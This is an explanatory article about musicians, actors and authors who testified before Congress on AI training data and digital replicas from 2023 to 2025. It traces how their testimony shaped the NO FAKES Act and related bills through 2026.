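# Musicians, actors and authors who testified to Congress on AI, 2023 to 2025

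## The first hearings in 2023: songwriters, an illustrator and an actor

Between 2023 and 2025, committees of the United States Congress heard testimony on generative AI, software that produces new text, images, music or speech. Companies build it with a program that finds patterns in enormous numbers of existing works, called training data. The witnesses included songwriters, singers, an illustrator, actors, union leaders and a novelist. They complained that AI companies had copied their works as training data without asking, and that other people were using AI to imitate their voices and faces. Artists often raised these complaints together, but different laws govern them.

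### How testimony works

Committees invite their witnesses. The chair picks most of them, and the minority party usually picks at least one. Each witness files a written statement, speaks for about five minutes, and then answers questions from committee members, who get about five minutes each. At the two Judiciary hearings described below, the chairs put the witnesses under oath before they testified. Members may send written questions afterwards, as Senator Thom Tillis did to all five witnesses in July 2023.

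The three 2023 hearings described here covered broad subjects, and no filed bill on voice imitation or training data was on the agenda. Witnesses could propose legislation, including its text, but only a member of Congress could file it. The artists tended to tell their stories aloud and put their detailed requests in their written statements.

### Copying a work and copying a voice

Copyright gives the creator of a song, picture or book the exclusive right to copy it. To train a model, a company has to download the works, and each download makes a copy. AI companies that don't have permission defend this copying as fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges decide case by case, weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

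Copyright covers a particular recording of a singer but not the sound of the singer's voice, so a new imitation may copy nothing that copyright protects. Singers have to rely instead on the right of publicity, which exists mostly in state law and lets people control commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), Senator Amy Klobuchar said that roughly half the states had such laws in July 2023. This uneven coverage mattered more once AI systems could make a voice clone from recordings of a person. A voice clone is a type of digital replica, a realistic computer-made copy of someone's voice or appearance in something that person did not perform.

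At the first hearing, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked the copyright lawyer Sy Damle about downloading all of Taylor Swift's songs without permission to train a model. The House Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023), records Damle's reply that this would be fair use if the training only extracted facts that copyright does not protect. Lieu then asked about the model writing a new song with lyrics like Swift's. Damle said this would not infringe copyright either, because nobody owns a style. He gave the same answer about the model singing the song in a voice very like hers, but said other laws might forbid it.

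### The composer, the songwriter and the fair use argument

The House Judiciary subcommittee on intellectual property held that first hearing on May 17, 2023. Its chair, Darrell Issa of California, expected it to be "the first of many AI hearings". The subcommittee has since added artificial intelligence to its name. On June 30, 2026, it was still hearing about AI companies that used creators' work without consent or compensation, according to House Judiciary Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin's Opening Statement at Subcommittee Hearing on Protecting Creators* (2026).

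Ashley Irwin, a film and television composer, spoke as president of the Society of Composers and Lyricists, which has more than 3,000 members. He said he did not want to block AI and had used non-generative versions of it for almost 30 years. He asked for "consent, credit, and compensation", a phrase that other artists repeated at later hearings.

His written version was much more specific. Irwin (2023), in *Statement of Ashley Irwin*, proposed a new Section 123 of the Copyright Act, under which using human-made works to "equip" an AI system would be infringement unless the creators had agreed in writing beforehand. (He disliked the word "training", which he thought suited athletes and animals.) The section would apply notwithstanding anything else in the Act, so on its face it would remove the fair use defence for AI training. The consent would have to come from the human creator, which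 matters in film music because the studio commonly owns the copyright.

A second clause would have let copyright owners sell licences jointly without breaking antitrust law. Irwin's history of his society helps explain the request. In 1984 federal labour officials ruled that composers and lyricists were independent contractors, not entitled to union status. Actors could bargain with studios over AI, and in 2023 they went on strike over it. Composers could not do the same, and as independent businesses they risked an antitrust suit if they agreed on prices together.

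Irwin's remaining requests were these:

- AI companies should pay creators a percentage of what they earn from selling AI-made works and from the associated advertising.
- Congress should make it illegal to strip a work of its identifying data, such as the author's name, even where nobody can prove that the person who did so meant to help infringement.
- Works generated by AI should get no copyright, and fair use should apply only to human-created works.

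Dan Navarro, a songwriter and voice actor who co-wrote Pat Benatar's hit "We Belong", spoke in support of the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of more than 100 arts organisations. He endorsed its seven principles. The main one required permission to use copyrighted works in AI and to use performers' voices and likenesses. He also wanted Congress to give AI developers no new copyright exemptions, and he wanted the developers to disclose what they had trained on, because creators cannot enforce their rights if they do not know a company has used their work.

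Navarro separated the two problems more clearly than anyone else on the panel. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas had played part of a song with AI-made imitations of the voices of Drake and the Weeknd. The song drew over half a million plays on Spotify before it was removed. Navarro asked where the royalties for such a song should go, since neither singer had agreed to it. He later distinguished ingesting trillions of pieces of data from imitating a voice, which he said concerns a single, very specific piece.

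The two musicians wanted slightly different payment systems. Irwin favoured collective licensing, in which one organisation sells permissions on behalf of many owners and shares out the money. Music already uses this system for radio and concerts, and registered songs and their writers have identifying numbers, so he thought it could be adapted. Asked how anyone would find out which works a model had used, he said that he wrote music and was not a technologist. Navarro could accept a blanket licence covering many works if he could still opt out, but he rejected compulsory licences, under which the law sets the terms and the owner cannot refuse. He said existing compulsory licences bring his own songs to listeners, whereas AI output "supersedes" them.

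Jeffrey Sedlik, a photographer who runs a non-profit registry project for images, said that stock photo agencies were already selling licences for AI training and that he had offered his own pictures on those terms for years. This bears directly on fair use, because if there is a working market for a use, taking the work without paying measurably harms that market.

Damle, a partner at the law firm Latham & Watkins and a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, argued the other side, though he stressed that he spoke only for himself. He accepted that training makes copies, and that copying whole works would infringe without a defence. But he argued that these copies are made to learn statistical facts about the works, and that copyright protects expression, not facts. Courts had excused wholesale copying for comparable purposes, as when Google scanned entire books so that people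 could search them and see short snippets. He treated a model's output as a separate question, since it infringes only if it reproduces someone's protected expression. He allowed that some models might well go too far, but said judges could deal with those as they had dealt with the video recorder and Napster. In his written statement, as quoted in the Federalist Society's *Congress Explores AI and Copyright Law*, he called existing law "more than up to the task".

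He then criticised the licensing proposals, arguing that a collective scheme would replace case-by-case judgment with "a rigid assumption that AI training is infringing" and would have to cover billions of items, far more than any comparable scheme in American law. Courthouse News' *'Human alchemy'* summarised him as saying that licensing would stifle AI development and be difficult to enforce. This slightly overstates his spoken remarks, in which he urged Congress to consider whether restrictions would hamper AI in the United States. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who agreed with him on fair use, estimated that with a trillion words in a training set, each author's share might come to about two cents. He added that payments could not be based on popularity, as they are on streaming services, because there is no way to tell how much of a given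 output comes from Stephen King and how much from a Reddit post.

Issa, who was not hostile to AI, challenged the comparison with human learning by pointing out that somebody pays for the textbooks students learn from. Damle said that whether AI companies should pay was "a different question". Irwin made a similar point to Issa's, saying that when the Beatles learned from older singers' records, every record and every radio play had earned a royalty.

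Five days later, Baumgarten (2023), another former general counsel of the Copyright Office, wrote to the subcommittee to rebut Damle. He said Damle had treated a question that depends on the facts as all but settled. Baumgarten, who disclosed that he had represented publishers in lawsuits over photocopying, recalled that many lawyers in the 1960s and after had been equally sure that photocopying was fair use. They had argued that getting permission from thousands of scattered authors was impossible and that American research would fall behind. Courts ruled against them in several leading cases, a voluntary collective licensing system developed, and photocopying continued.

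The precedent weakens the claim that licensing must stifle a technology. It is a weaker answer to Callison-Burch's objection, because an office that photocopies a journal article knows which article it copied, while a model's output doesn't come with a record of the works behind it. IPWatchdog's *Artists Tell House IP Subcommittee in AI Hearing* (2023) reported that the artists would all accept training on their work if they were paid, but most of the witnesses could not say how payment would work.

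### Karla Ortiz before the Senate

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on intellectual property held its copyright hearing on July 12, 2023. Karla Ortiz, a San Francisco illustrator and concept artist whose designs shaped the look of Marvel's *Doctor Strange*, testified alongside Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy. Ortiz was suing Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, accusing them of using her art as training material.

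Ortiz (2023), in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz*, traced her concern to April 2022, when she came across a website of AI images labelled with the names of artists, including some of her friends. Her friends had not known about it, and the site's operators ignored requests to take names down. That autumn she looked into the larger image generators and found that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney drew on LAION, a collection of 5.8 billion pairs of images and captions from the web. A non-profit that Stability AI had helped to fund assembled the collection, and it contained almost all of her fine art. Users were also typing artists' names into the generators to get pictures in those artists' styles. By her count, they had used the name of the Polish painter Greg Rutkowski about 400,000 times by December 2022. She wrote that companies had done all this "without consent, credit, or compensation".

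Brooks disputed little of the factual account. He told the senators that Stability trained on a subset of about two billion images and had no payment arrangement with their owners. He defended the practice as fair use and said the company was accepting opt-outs and had received requests covering 160 million images.

Ortiz thought opting out was close to worthless. Developers cannot practically remove what a trained model has learned from a picture, so a late request protects nothing in versions already released. Opting out also leaves artists to search billions of entries repeatedly for work that other people may have uploaded. Brooks partly supported her point about trained models when he explained that some new releases were only adjusted versions of older models and might keep what those models had learned. Ortiz wanted companies to ask artists first. Her community suggested that developers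 start over with public domain works and license anything else. She doubted that she would sell such a licence herself, but said artists should have the choice.

In her spoken statement she boiled her requests down to "consent, credit, compensation, and transparency". On paper, Ortiz set out three remedies:

1. Congress should amend the Copyright Act to reaffirm that only human authors can hold copyright.
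2. Congress should empower existing agencies to regulate training data. They could require companies to disclose it, limit the kinds of data they may use, and close the loophole through which a research body gathers material that a business then exploits. Artists and other affected workers should have a say in the rules, as should technical experts who had never worked for AI companies.
3. People whose data a company used without consent should be able to sue in federal court for statutory damages, which are sums fixed by law that a plaintiff can collect without proving a financial loss. Congress could do this through the Copyright Act or through a federal right of publicity.

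Copyright owners can already sue for infringement, and seek statutory damages if they registered their works in time. The third request would have mattered most if courts accepted the fair use defence, because it would have given artists a claim that did not depend on defeating that defence.

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, defended training to the senators as a "non-expressive use", meaning that the copying does not deliver the author's original expression to a new audience. Courts had approved such copying for search engines and plagiarism detectors. However, Sag said the model's outputs must not resemble its inputs too closely. Ortiz cited a study by researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University, who estimated that 1.88 percent of the images they generated closely reproduced images in the training collection. The researchers had compared outputs with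 only a small part of that collection, so the true figure could be higher.

Ortiz's main objection was that companies had used artists' work to build a cheap competitor to those same artists, which would be true even if no output ever resembled a particular painting. When Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked whether training could be fair if the results replaced human work, Sag answered that "commercial replacement should not be the test". The Copyright Office did not fully endorse either view when it reported on training in May 2025. According to Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Releases Third Report on AI Copyrightability*, the Office found that whether training is fair use depends on which works a company used, where it got them, what it used them for, and how it controlled the output. The Office also suggested that commercial training may fall outside fair use.

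Jeffrey Harleston, general counsel of Universal Music Group, asked the same panel for a federal right of publicity, visibility into training data, and labels on AI-generated content. He agreed with Blackburn that the new right should preempt, or override, state law because state rules were inconsistent.

He met hardly any resistance on voice clones, and most of the people who defended training on copyrighted works were willing to see Congress act on them. Sag said that ordinary people as well as stars deserved protection from digital replicas, and Brooks thought some legislation on the improper use of a person's voice might make sense. In May, Callison-Burch had said he was in "absolute agreement" with the artists about imitation, and even Damle had suggested looking at laws outside copyright.

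### Clark Gregg and biometric data

The actor Clark Gregg, who plays Agent Coulson in the Marvel films, testified at a data privacy hearing on October 18, 2023, before a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. His union, SAG-AFTRA, had been on strike against the film and television studios since July, partly over AI copies of performers. His prepared statement did not mention the NO FAKES Act, a proposal on digital replicas that four senators had published as a discussion draft six days earlier, though some press coverage linked his appearance to it.

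Gregg asked for national privacy rules covering biometric data, the physical traits that identify a person, such as voiceprints, facial maps and gait. He wanted companies to answer for how and why they collect this data, who has access to it, and what happens to it when a contract ends or a breach occurs. He argued that the risk extended well beyond actors, since criminals were using stolen voices to defraud grandmothers and executives. He also mentioned a dental insurance advertisement that had used Tom Hanks's likeness that month.

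The press had some basis for the connection, because towards the end Gregg said Congress must also prevent the misappropriation of creators' "digital identity", including their performances, and he wanted protection against AI systems that mimic their work. But a privacy law controls what a company may collect and keep about a person, whereas a digital replica law would make someone liable for producing or publishing an imitation, even if the recordings of an actor's voice came from a publicly available film or any other source.

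Union leaders also spoke at Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums that autumn. These were closed-door discussions outside the committee system with no sworn testimony, so they were not hearings.

The privacy bill that followed Gregg's testimony was the American Privacy Rights Act. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, released a draft in April 2024, and Rodgers introduced it in the House that June. It classed biometric information as sensitive data and, with exceptions, would have required companies to get a person's consent before collecting it. Rodgers's committee scheduled a markup for June 27, 2024, to amend the bill and vote on it. House Republican leaders opposed the bill, and the committee cancelled the meeting shortly before it was due to start. Neither the full committee nor the House ever voted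 on the bill, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

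## The 2024 hearings on cloned voices and faces

When performers next testified, in February 2024, they had two legislative proposals to discuss. The first was the NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe), a Senate discussion draft dated October 12, 2023. Its four sponsors, Democrats Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Thom Tillis, wanted comments before filing a bill. The second was the No AI FRAUD Act, H.R. 6943, which Representatives María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced with three colleagues on January 10, 2024.

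### What the two proposals would have done

Both proposals went further than most state rights of publicity. They covered songs and films as well as advertisements and merchandise, and they protected everyone, including people who made no money from their voice or face.

The Senate draft applied to new, computer-generated voices and images that were nearly indistinguishable from the real person, according to Manatt's *A Federal Right of Publicity for the Age of AI*. Coons later explained that anyone who produced a replica without permission would be liable, as would any platform that hosted or distributed one knowing it was unauthorised (Iyer, 2024, in *Transcript*). Damages started at $5,000 per violation, as Newsio's *New Senate bill proposes to punish makers of AI-generated deepfakes* (2023) reported. The right lasted for 70 years after death, a term the senators took from copyright law.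 Exempt uses included news and sports broadcasts, documentaries, biographical works, parody and satire (Fudzilla, 2023). People needed a lawyer or a union to license a replica of themselves.

The House bill, which AGORA's *No AI FRAUD Act* (2024) reproduces, gave everyone a property right in their likeness and voice that was "freely transferable and descendible". A company that offered a tool built mainly to copy particular people would owe at least $50,000 per violation. Anyone who knowingly published an unauthorised replica would owe at least $5,000, and people who knowingly helped either of them would also be liable. Heirs would hold the right for ten years after a death. After that, it would end once they had gone two years without using it commercially, so the estate of a singer who stayed in demand might have kept it indefinitely.

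Unlike the Senate draft, the House bill had no list of exempt uses that a filmmaker could check beforehand, so the filmmaker might have to wait for a court to decide. A defendant could raise the First Amendment, and a judge would then weigh the public's interest in the work against the person's property right. The judge could consider whether the use was commercial, whether the work needed that particular person to make its point, and whether it competed with the person's own work.

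### Lainey Wilson's gummy advertisements

Darrell Issa's House subcommittee met in Los Angeles on February 2, 2024, two days before the Grammy Awards. Lainey Wilson, then the Country Music Association's Entertainer of the Year, spoke for the Human Artistry Campaign, the coalition whose principles Dan Navarro had endorsed the year before. She called it a "gut punch" to have your name, likeness or voice taken and used in ways you would never allow.

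Under questioning, according to the House Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, Wilson said that the previous summer she had seen a Facebook advertisement claiming she had lost 70 pounds by eating weight-loss gummies. She had lost a little weight, which she put down to playing more than 180 shows in a year. Each time her team got an advertisement removed, another appeared, until they could not keep up. Members of her crew asked her about the gummies. Other advertisements used her voice to sell pots and pans, and at songwriting sessions people had shown her how they could pitch her a song in a copy of her voice.

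She wanted artists to choose whether anyone could clone them, and she asked Congress to support the No AI FRAUD Act, which she called "a great place to start". The sponsors had filed the bill three weeks before she testified, and she proposed no wording of her own.

Harvey Mason Jr., a record producer who runs the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, asked for the same bill on behalf of more than 20,000 members. He repeated the complaint about uneven state laws. He also said the fake Drake and Weeknd song was taken down through a copyright notice, which Drake's side could send only because the song happened to contain a sample of a real recording.

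Christopher Mohr, president of the Software and Information Industry Association, took no position on either proposal but warned against a broad law. He said existing statutes already covered many of the harms. For example, the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, lets a celebrity sue over a false endorsement. He argued that because a right over identity also regulates speech, courts would examine it strictly, and Congress would have to aim at a specific harm and leave room for expressive works. He did want Congress to act on sexually explicit deepfakes.

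The gummies advertisement fit Mohr's argument rather well. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said Wilson could already sue and win, as people had in similar cases since the early 1900s. But suing one advertiser doesn't remove the next advertisement, and Wilson needed the platforms to do that. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. It makes an exception for intellectual property, but courts disagree about whether that includes state publicity rights. Nothing happened when Rothman reported that someone was impersonating her online, but her copyrighted picture came down immediately when she reported that someone was using it. The No AI FRAUD Act classed the new right as intellectual property for the purposes of Section 230, which was probably the most useful thing it offered Wilson.

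### A new singer and her first contract

Rothman (2024) argued in *House Hearing on AI Takes Seriously the Dangers of Transferring Rights* that both proposals would let a record label own a singer's voice forever. Rothman objected mainly to the words "freely transferable".

Suppose a 19-year-old singer gets her first offer from a label, and the contract permanently transfers the rights in her voice and likeness. She brings a lawyer, as the House bill required for any agreement to use a replica of her in a new song. The lawyer objects to the clause, but the label refuses to drop it, and she signs because she has no other offer. Five years later she is famous and leaves the label. It can now train a model on her old recordings, release new songs in her voice with lyrics she would never sing, and sue her if she releases an AI version of her own voice. The label doesn't need her consent for the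 new songs, because the bill required the consent of whoever held the right, which is now the label.

Rothman also said the label could sue the singer for recording and performing new songs herself. That is doubtful for ordinary singing, because the bill limited its definition of a voice replica to things the person "did not actually perform". The definition covering images had no such limit, so the label might have been able to sue over a digitally edited video of her.

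Representative Matt Gaetz of Florida asked why he shouldn't be able to sell his voice to a robot and buy a sailboat with the money. Mason agreed that he should be able to, and pointed to the lawyer requirement as a safeguard. Rothman replied that a lawyer would not give a young artist any more bargaining power. Wilson said "Oh, for sure" when Issa asked whether the people who first signed her would have wanted her to sign away many things, including rights of this kind.

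Rothman did not object to licences for specific uses, such as one song in one film. She also suggested that Congress could let a label sue over fakes of its artists while they were under contract, without letting the label own their voices.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Rothman was confident in state law and had said that Taylor Swift could sue over deepfakes in Tennessee. But Dean (2024) wrote in *Questions for the Record from Rep. Dean for Ms. Jennifer Rothman* that, as she understood it, Tennessee's right of publicity did not cover voices. In March 2024, the state added voices to the law through the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security), which also let people sue those who distribute tools made mainly for unauthorised cloning. The act took effect on July 1, 2024, according to a filing by the Motion Picture Association (2024).

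### The Senate hearing on the NO FAKES draft

Coons chaired a hearing on the Senate draft on April 30, 2024. One of his witnesses was Tahliah Barnett, a British singer, dancer and actor who performs as FKA twigs. She had spent the past year developing a replica of herself that could speak in her exact tone of voice, and had tried it in French, Korean and Japanese. In *Statement for US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property*, FKA twigs (2024) said the replica would handle her social media while she worked in the studio. She objected to other people replicating her without asking. She had found songs online that she had never made, including collaborations with other artists.

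She therefore wanted a right that she could license. In her written answers, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Tahliah Debrett Barnett (FKA twigs)*, Barnett (2024) asked for licences to expire and for her estate to keep control permanently after her death. She also wrote that when someone leaked 85 of her unreleased songs, her label sent takedown notices and the songs disappeared. She doubted this would have happened if the platforms had faced no liability. She wanted the same kind of remedy for her voice that copyright had given her for her recordings.

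Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, had also been the subject of a deepfake. In late 2023, while members were voting on the contract he had negotiated to end their strike, someone posted a video in which he appeared to urge them to reject it. In *Written Testimony of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland* (2024), he noted that the caption included a disclaimer, but many members never read it. His case supports a new federal right better than the gummies case does, because nobody was selling anything and a law limited to commercial uses would not have helped him.

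He backed the draft but wanted changes, which he set out at the hearing and afterwards in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Duncan Crabtree-Ireland* (2024):

- Transfers and licences made during a person's lifetime should run out, perhaps after seven years. He took the figure from the California rule that the actress Olivia de Havilland had used to escape her studio contract.
- The right should never expire after death.
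- Platforms should follow "notice and stay down". Under copyright's notice and takedown procedure, an uploader can object, and the material goes back up unless the owner sues. SAG-AFTRA had received many baseless objections from people betting that it would not go to court.
- Preemption should reach only conflicting state laws on digital replicas in audiovisual works and sound recordings.

At the hearing, he said performers should be able to transfer the right, within time limits. In his written answers, he was open to a rule that performers always keep ownership and only lease their replicas for specific uses, which is close to Rothman's position.

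Robert Kyncl, chief executive of FKA twigs's label, Warner Music Group, wanted artists to be free to transfer the right entirely. He also asked for penalties for AI developers and platforms that knowingly violated it. He said streaming services divide a fixed pool of revenue, so a fake song takes money from the artist it imitates.

### The union and the studios

The union and the film studios disagreed about movies that portray real people. Ben Sheffner, a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, relied on the First Amendment. A law that restricts speech because of its content must survive strict scrutiny, which means the government must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than that interest requires. In *Testimony of Benjamin S. Sheffner*, Sheffner (2024) accepted that courts might find such an interest in protecting living performers from losing work to their own replicas,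 but he saw none in stopping filmmakers from depicting public figures. The hero of *Forrest Gump* (1994) talks with Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon, and Sheffner said that requiring their heirs' consent would have let the heirs censor the film.

He wanted the exemptions in the statute so that a studio would know what the law allowed before spending tens of millions of dollars. He cited a convicted murderer who sued over a television film about him. The claim failed on First Amendment grounds, but only after eight years, and an early court order, later overturned, had barred the broadcast.

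Crabtree-Ireland answered that the First Amendment did not require broad exemptions and that judges should weigh each case. Many judges already test whether a work has transformed the person into something new. He gave the example of a character who becomes a futuristic space reporter with hot pink hair, which the test protects. The test did not protect a video game in which a college football player's double simply played college football. By the same reasoning, a replica of an actor that simply acts would probably need the actor's permission. He also worried that fixed exemptions would cover uses nobody could yet foresee.

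FKA twigs objected in particular to the biographical exemption. She said that if a studio used her exact face and voice to tell her life story, audiences would take it for an autobiography. The studio could still hire an actor to play her.

Sheffner's murder case shows how expensive it can be to leave these questions to judges, but it concerned a conventional docudrama. Of the films he discussed, only *Forrest Gump* relied on anything like a replica, and only in short scenes. A studio that has to cast an actor can still tell the story, so the burden on speech looks smaller than he suggested. The two sides were also fairly close. Crabtree-Ireland called the draft's exemptions "not that far off", and Sheffner was willing to exclude deceptive uses from them.

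Lisa Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thought the draft was too broad and vague to be constitutional but believed Congress could fix it. She wanted platforms to be liable only when they actually knew about a fake, and uploaders to be able to contest a takedown.

### The bill of July 2024

The four senators filed a revised NO FAKES Act on July 31, 2024. *NO FAKES Act of 2024 Section-by-Section* (2024) shows how they settled most of these arguments:

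| Issue | What witnesses wanted | July 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer during life | Kyncl: allow it. Rothman: forbid it | Forbidden; licences only |
| Length of a licence | Crabtree-Ireland: about seven years | Ten years for adults, five for minors, both renewable |
| After death | Crabtree-Ireland and FKA twigs: permanent. Sheffner: no right over expressive works | Ten years, renewable while in public use, up to 70 |
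| Contested takedowns | Crabtree-Ireland: no counter-notices. Ramsey: allow them | Platform may restore material if the uploader sues within 14 days |
| State laws | Sheffner: preempt those on replicas in expressive works. FKA twigs: let states add protections | Preempted, except for laws in existence by January 2, 2025, and some others |

The senators dropped the lawyer requirement. A licence now had to be in writing and describe the intended uses, unless a union contract governed it. The 19-year-old singer could no longer lose control of her voice permanently, because her label's licence would run out when she was 29 unless she renewed it. But songs the label had already made with her replica could stay on sale, and the label could sue over fakes of her, much as Rothman had suggested.

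Liability now required actual knowledge that a replica was unauthorised, or a deliberate effort to avoid finding out. A platform got a safe harbor if it removed a fake as soon as feasible after a proper notice. Individuals and platforms faced minimum damages of $5,000, and other companies faced a minimum of $25,000.

The studios kept their list of exemptions, including the one for biographical works, but a film would lose that exemption if its makers deliberately created a false impression that the person had taken part. This partly addressed FKA twigs's complaint, although a studio that made clear she was not involved could presumably still have used her face. The Motion Picture Association (2024) endorsed the bill on the day the senators filed it, and so did SAG-AFTRA and the major record labels, according to *Entertainment Industry Backs Bill to Outlaw AI Deepfakes*.

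Salazar and Dean introduced a matching bill in the House that September, joined by the other three original sponsors of the No AI FRAUD Act. Neither chamber voted on it. The No AI FRAUD Act never left committee, according to BillTrack50's *No AI FRAUD Act* (2024). All of these bills expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, and the sponsors of NO FAKES filed a new version that spring.

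## Martina McBride and the NO FAKES Act, 2025 to 2026

The sponsors introduced their new version of the NO FAKES Act in April 2025 as S. 1367. Marsha Blackburn, who by then chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, held a hearing on the bill on May 21. Her best-known witness was Martina McBride, a country singer who has sold more than 23 million albums.

Two days earlier, President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill by Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. The law makes it a crime to publish sexually explicit images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint. McBride and other supporters of the NO FAKES Act wanted Congress to go further and protect people's voices and faces in general.

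### What McBride asked for

McBride's song "Independence Day" is about domestic violence. In *Statement of Martina McBride* (2025), she wrote that some fans had realised while listening to it that they needed to leave an abusive partner. She asked the senators to imagine a clone of her voice singing songs that "belittle or justify abuse". She wanted people to be able to refuse such uses of their voices and have harmful fakes removed without going to court. The NO FAKES Act (S. 1367) already offered both, and she asked for no changes to it.

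The abusive song was hypothetical, whereas Lainey Wilson and FKA twigs had found actual fakes of themselves. McBride described her own experience when Chris Coons questioned her. According to Lima-Strong's *Senate Holds Hearing On AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act* (2025), she said one of her fans had sold a house and sent the money to someone the fan believed was McBride. Because she regularly appears on stage before thousands of people, she also worried that a deceived fan might want revenge. She had just realised that she herself had bought a collagen supplement from an Instagram advertisement featuring LeAnn Rimes, without knowing whether it was really Rimes.

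McBride said that after more than 30 years in the business she had "the luxury" of worrying more about her reputation than about money, but that younger artists could lose both work and the trust of their new fans.

### The labels, YouTube and Consumer Reports

Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, supported the bill without reservations. He liked that a platform could avoid liability for its users' uploads by removing a fake and keeping it down. He thought the artist should be able to sue if one of the platform's own employees had uploaded the fake.

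Suzana Carlos, YouTube's head of music policy, also supported the bill because she preferred one federal rule to differing state laws. YouTube already let people request the removal of fakes of themselves, but Carlos didn't know whether removal took hours or days when Blackburn asked.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri asked Carlos whether Google trained AI on music that artists uploaded to YouTube. She said YouTube shared data with Google "in accordance with our agreements". Hawley took this to mean that artists had no further say once they clicked to accept the terms of service, and called it a huge problem. NO FAKES would not have solved it, because the bill regulates digital replicas and does not cover training data.

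Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports focused more on the companies that make cloning tools, and his opening statement didn't mention NO FAKES. The consumer group had examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no reasonable technical check that the person being cloned had agreed. Customers only had to tick a box. Brookman wanted stricter obligations for developers of tools that people will mostly use to do harm, and more staff for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

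Christen Price, a lawyer at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, said her group wanted NO FAKES in addition to TAKE IT DOWN, the new criminal law, because TAKE IT DOWN relied on the government to enforce it, while NO FAKES would let victims sue.

### The ten-year halt to state AI laws

House Republicans had just put a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI into their budget bill. Price and Brookman opposed it at the hearing. Brookman said the states had led the way on privacy, deepfakes and the copying of performers. Price said AI companies would take a moratorium as permission to do whatever they wanted in the meantime.

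Blackburn agreed with them, although most supporters of the moratorium were in her own party. She wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, and said Congress couldn't call for a moratorium "until we pass something that is federally preemptive". This is consistent with her own bill, NO FAKES, which would also block some state laws but would replace them with a federal right, as the moratorium would not have done.

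Blackburn and Cruz later negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium, but the deal collapsed. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. The two senators still disagreed about AI when NO FAKES reached the Senate floor the following year.

### The revised bill of May 2026

S. 1367 never got a markup. On May 20, 2026, the sponsors filed a revised bill, S. 4591 in the Senate and H.R. 8915 in the House. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026) listed three changes:

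- People whose uploads a platform removed could file a counter-notice to contest the removal.
- Libraries, archives and research institutions got an exemption.
- Music streaming services got technical fixes.

The White House had recommended a law of this kind in its legislative framework for AI. A year earlier, Coons had named TikTok and Meta as holdouts. TikTok now endorsed the bill, but Meta was not on the sponsors' list. Spotify said there was "still work to do", and its trade association said some issues remained unresolved. The National Music Publishers' Association supported the bill but also wanted protection against unlicensed training.

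The Judiciary Committee amended the bill in June. The amended text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), keeps the property right and the time limits on licences from the 2024 bill. A minor's licence also needs a court's approval and ends when the minor turns 18.

The committee also tightened the licensing rules. Adults must now sign their own licences, so a manager can't sign for a singer. Creditors can't seize the right in a bankruptcy. The amendments also help estates. Heirs who want to renew the right after its first ten years must still show that they are using the person's voice or likeness publicly, but under the committee's text, having an old record on sale is enough, so renewal would be easy for the heirs of an artist with as many records as McBride.

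Another amendment protects people from liability for making a replica that looks or sounds like a stranger purely by coincidence, if the stranger is not publicly known or has a voice or likeness with no commercial value.

The bill still exempts news, sports, documentaries, biographical works, satire and parody. It also exempts commentary, criticism, scholarship, fleeting or negligible uses, and advertisements for exempt works if the replica is relevant to the work. None of the exemptions covers sexually explicit replicas.

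The cut-off date for state laws is still January 2, 2025, so the ELVIS Act would remain in force. The bill would preempt newer state rights against replicas in expressive works, such as songs and films, but not state laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas.

Some harms that witnesses described in 2025 fall outside the bill. It covers replicas made available to the public, which may not include a scammer's private call or message. Only the person imitated, a minor's parent or guardian, a later holder of the right, or in some cases a record company can sue. So the fan who sold a house would have had no claim, although McBride might have had one if the impostor had used a public replica of her.

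Developers of most of the tools that worried Brookman would also avoid liability. A developer is liable only if its product is mainly designed or marketed to copy specifically identified people without permission, or has little other commercial use. A general voice cloner that works on any recording probably doesn't meet that test, even if it never checks for consent.

### A cloned song, from notice to lawsuit

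Suppose someone uploads the song McBride feared, in which a clone of her voice excuses a violent husband, to a large video site.

McBride, her representative or her record label sends the site a signed notice. It identifies her and the song, gives the song's location, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and no exemption applies.

The site must take the song down as soon as is technologically and practically feasible, but unlike TAKE IT DOWN, the bill sets no deadline in hours. The site must also remove identical copies that users upload later, which it finds with a digital fingerprint, a code that matches one file. This would have spared Wilson some of her repeated complaints about the gummies advertisements. But the fingerprint can't be used to detect McBride's voice, so she would need to send another notice for a new song made with the same clone. She would also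 have to report any copies already on the site.

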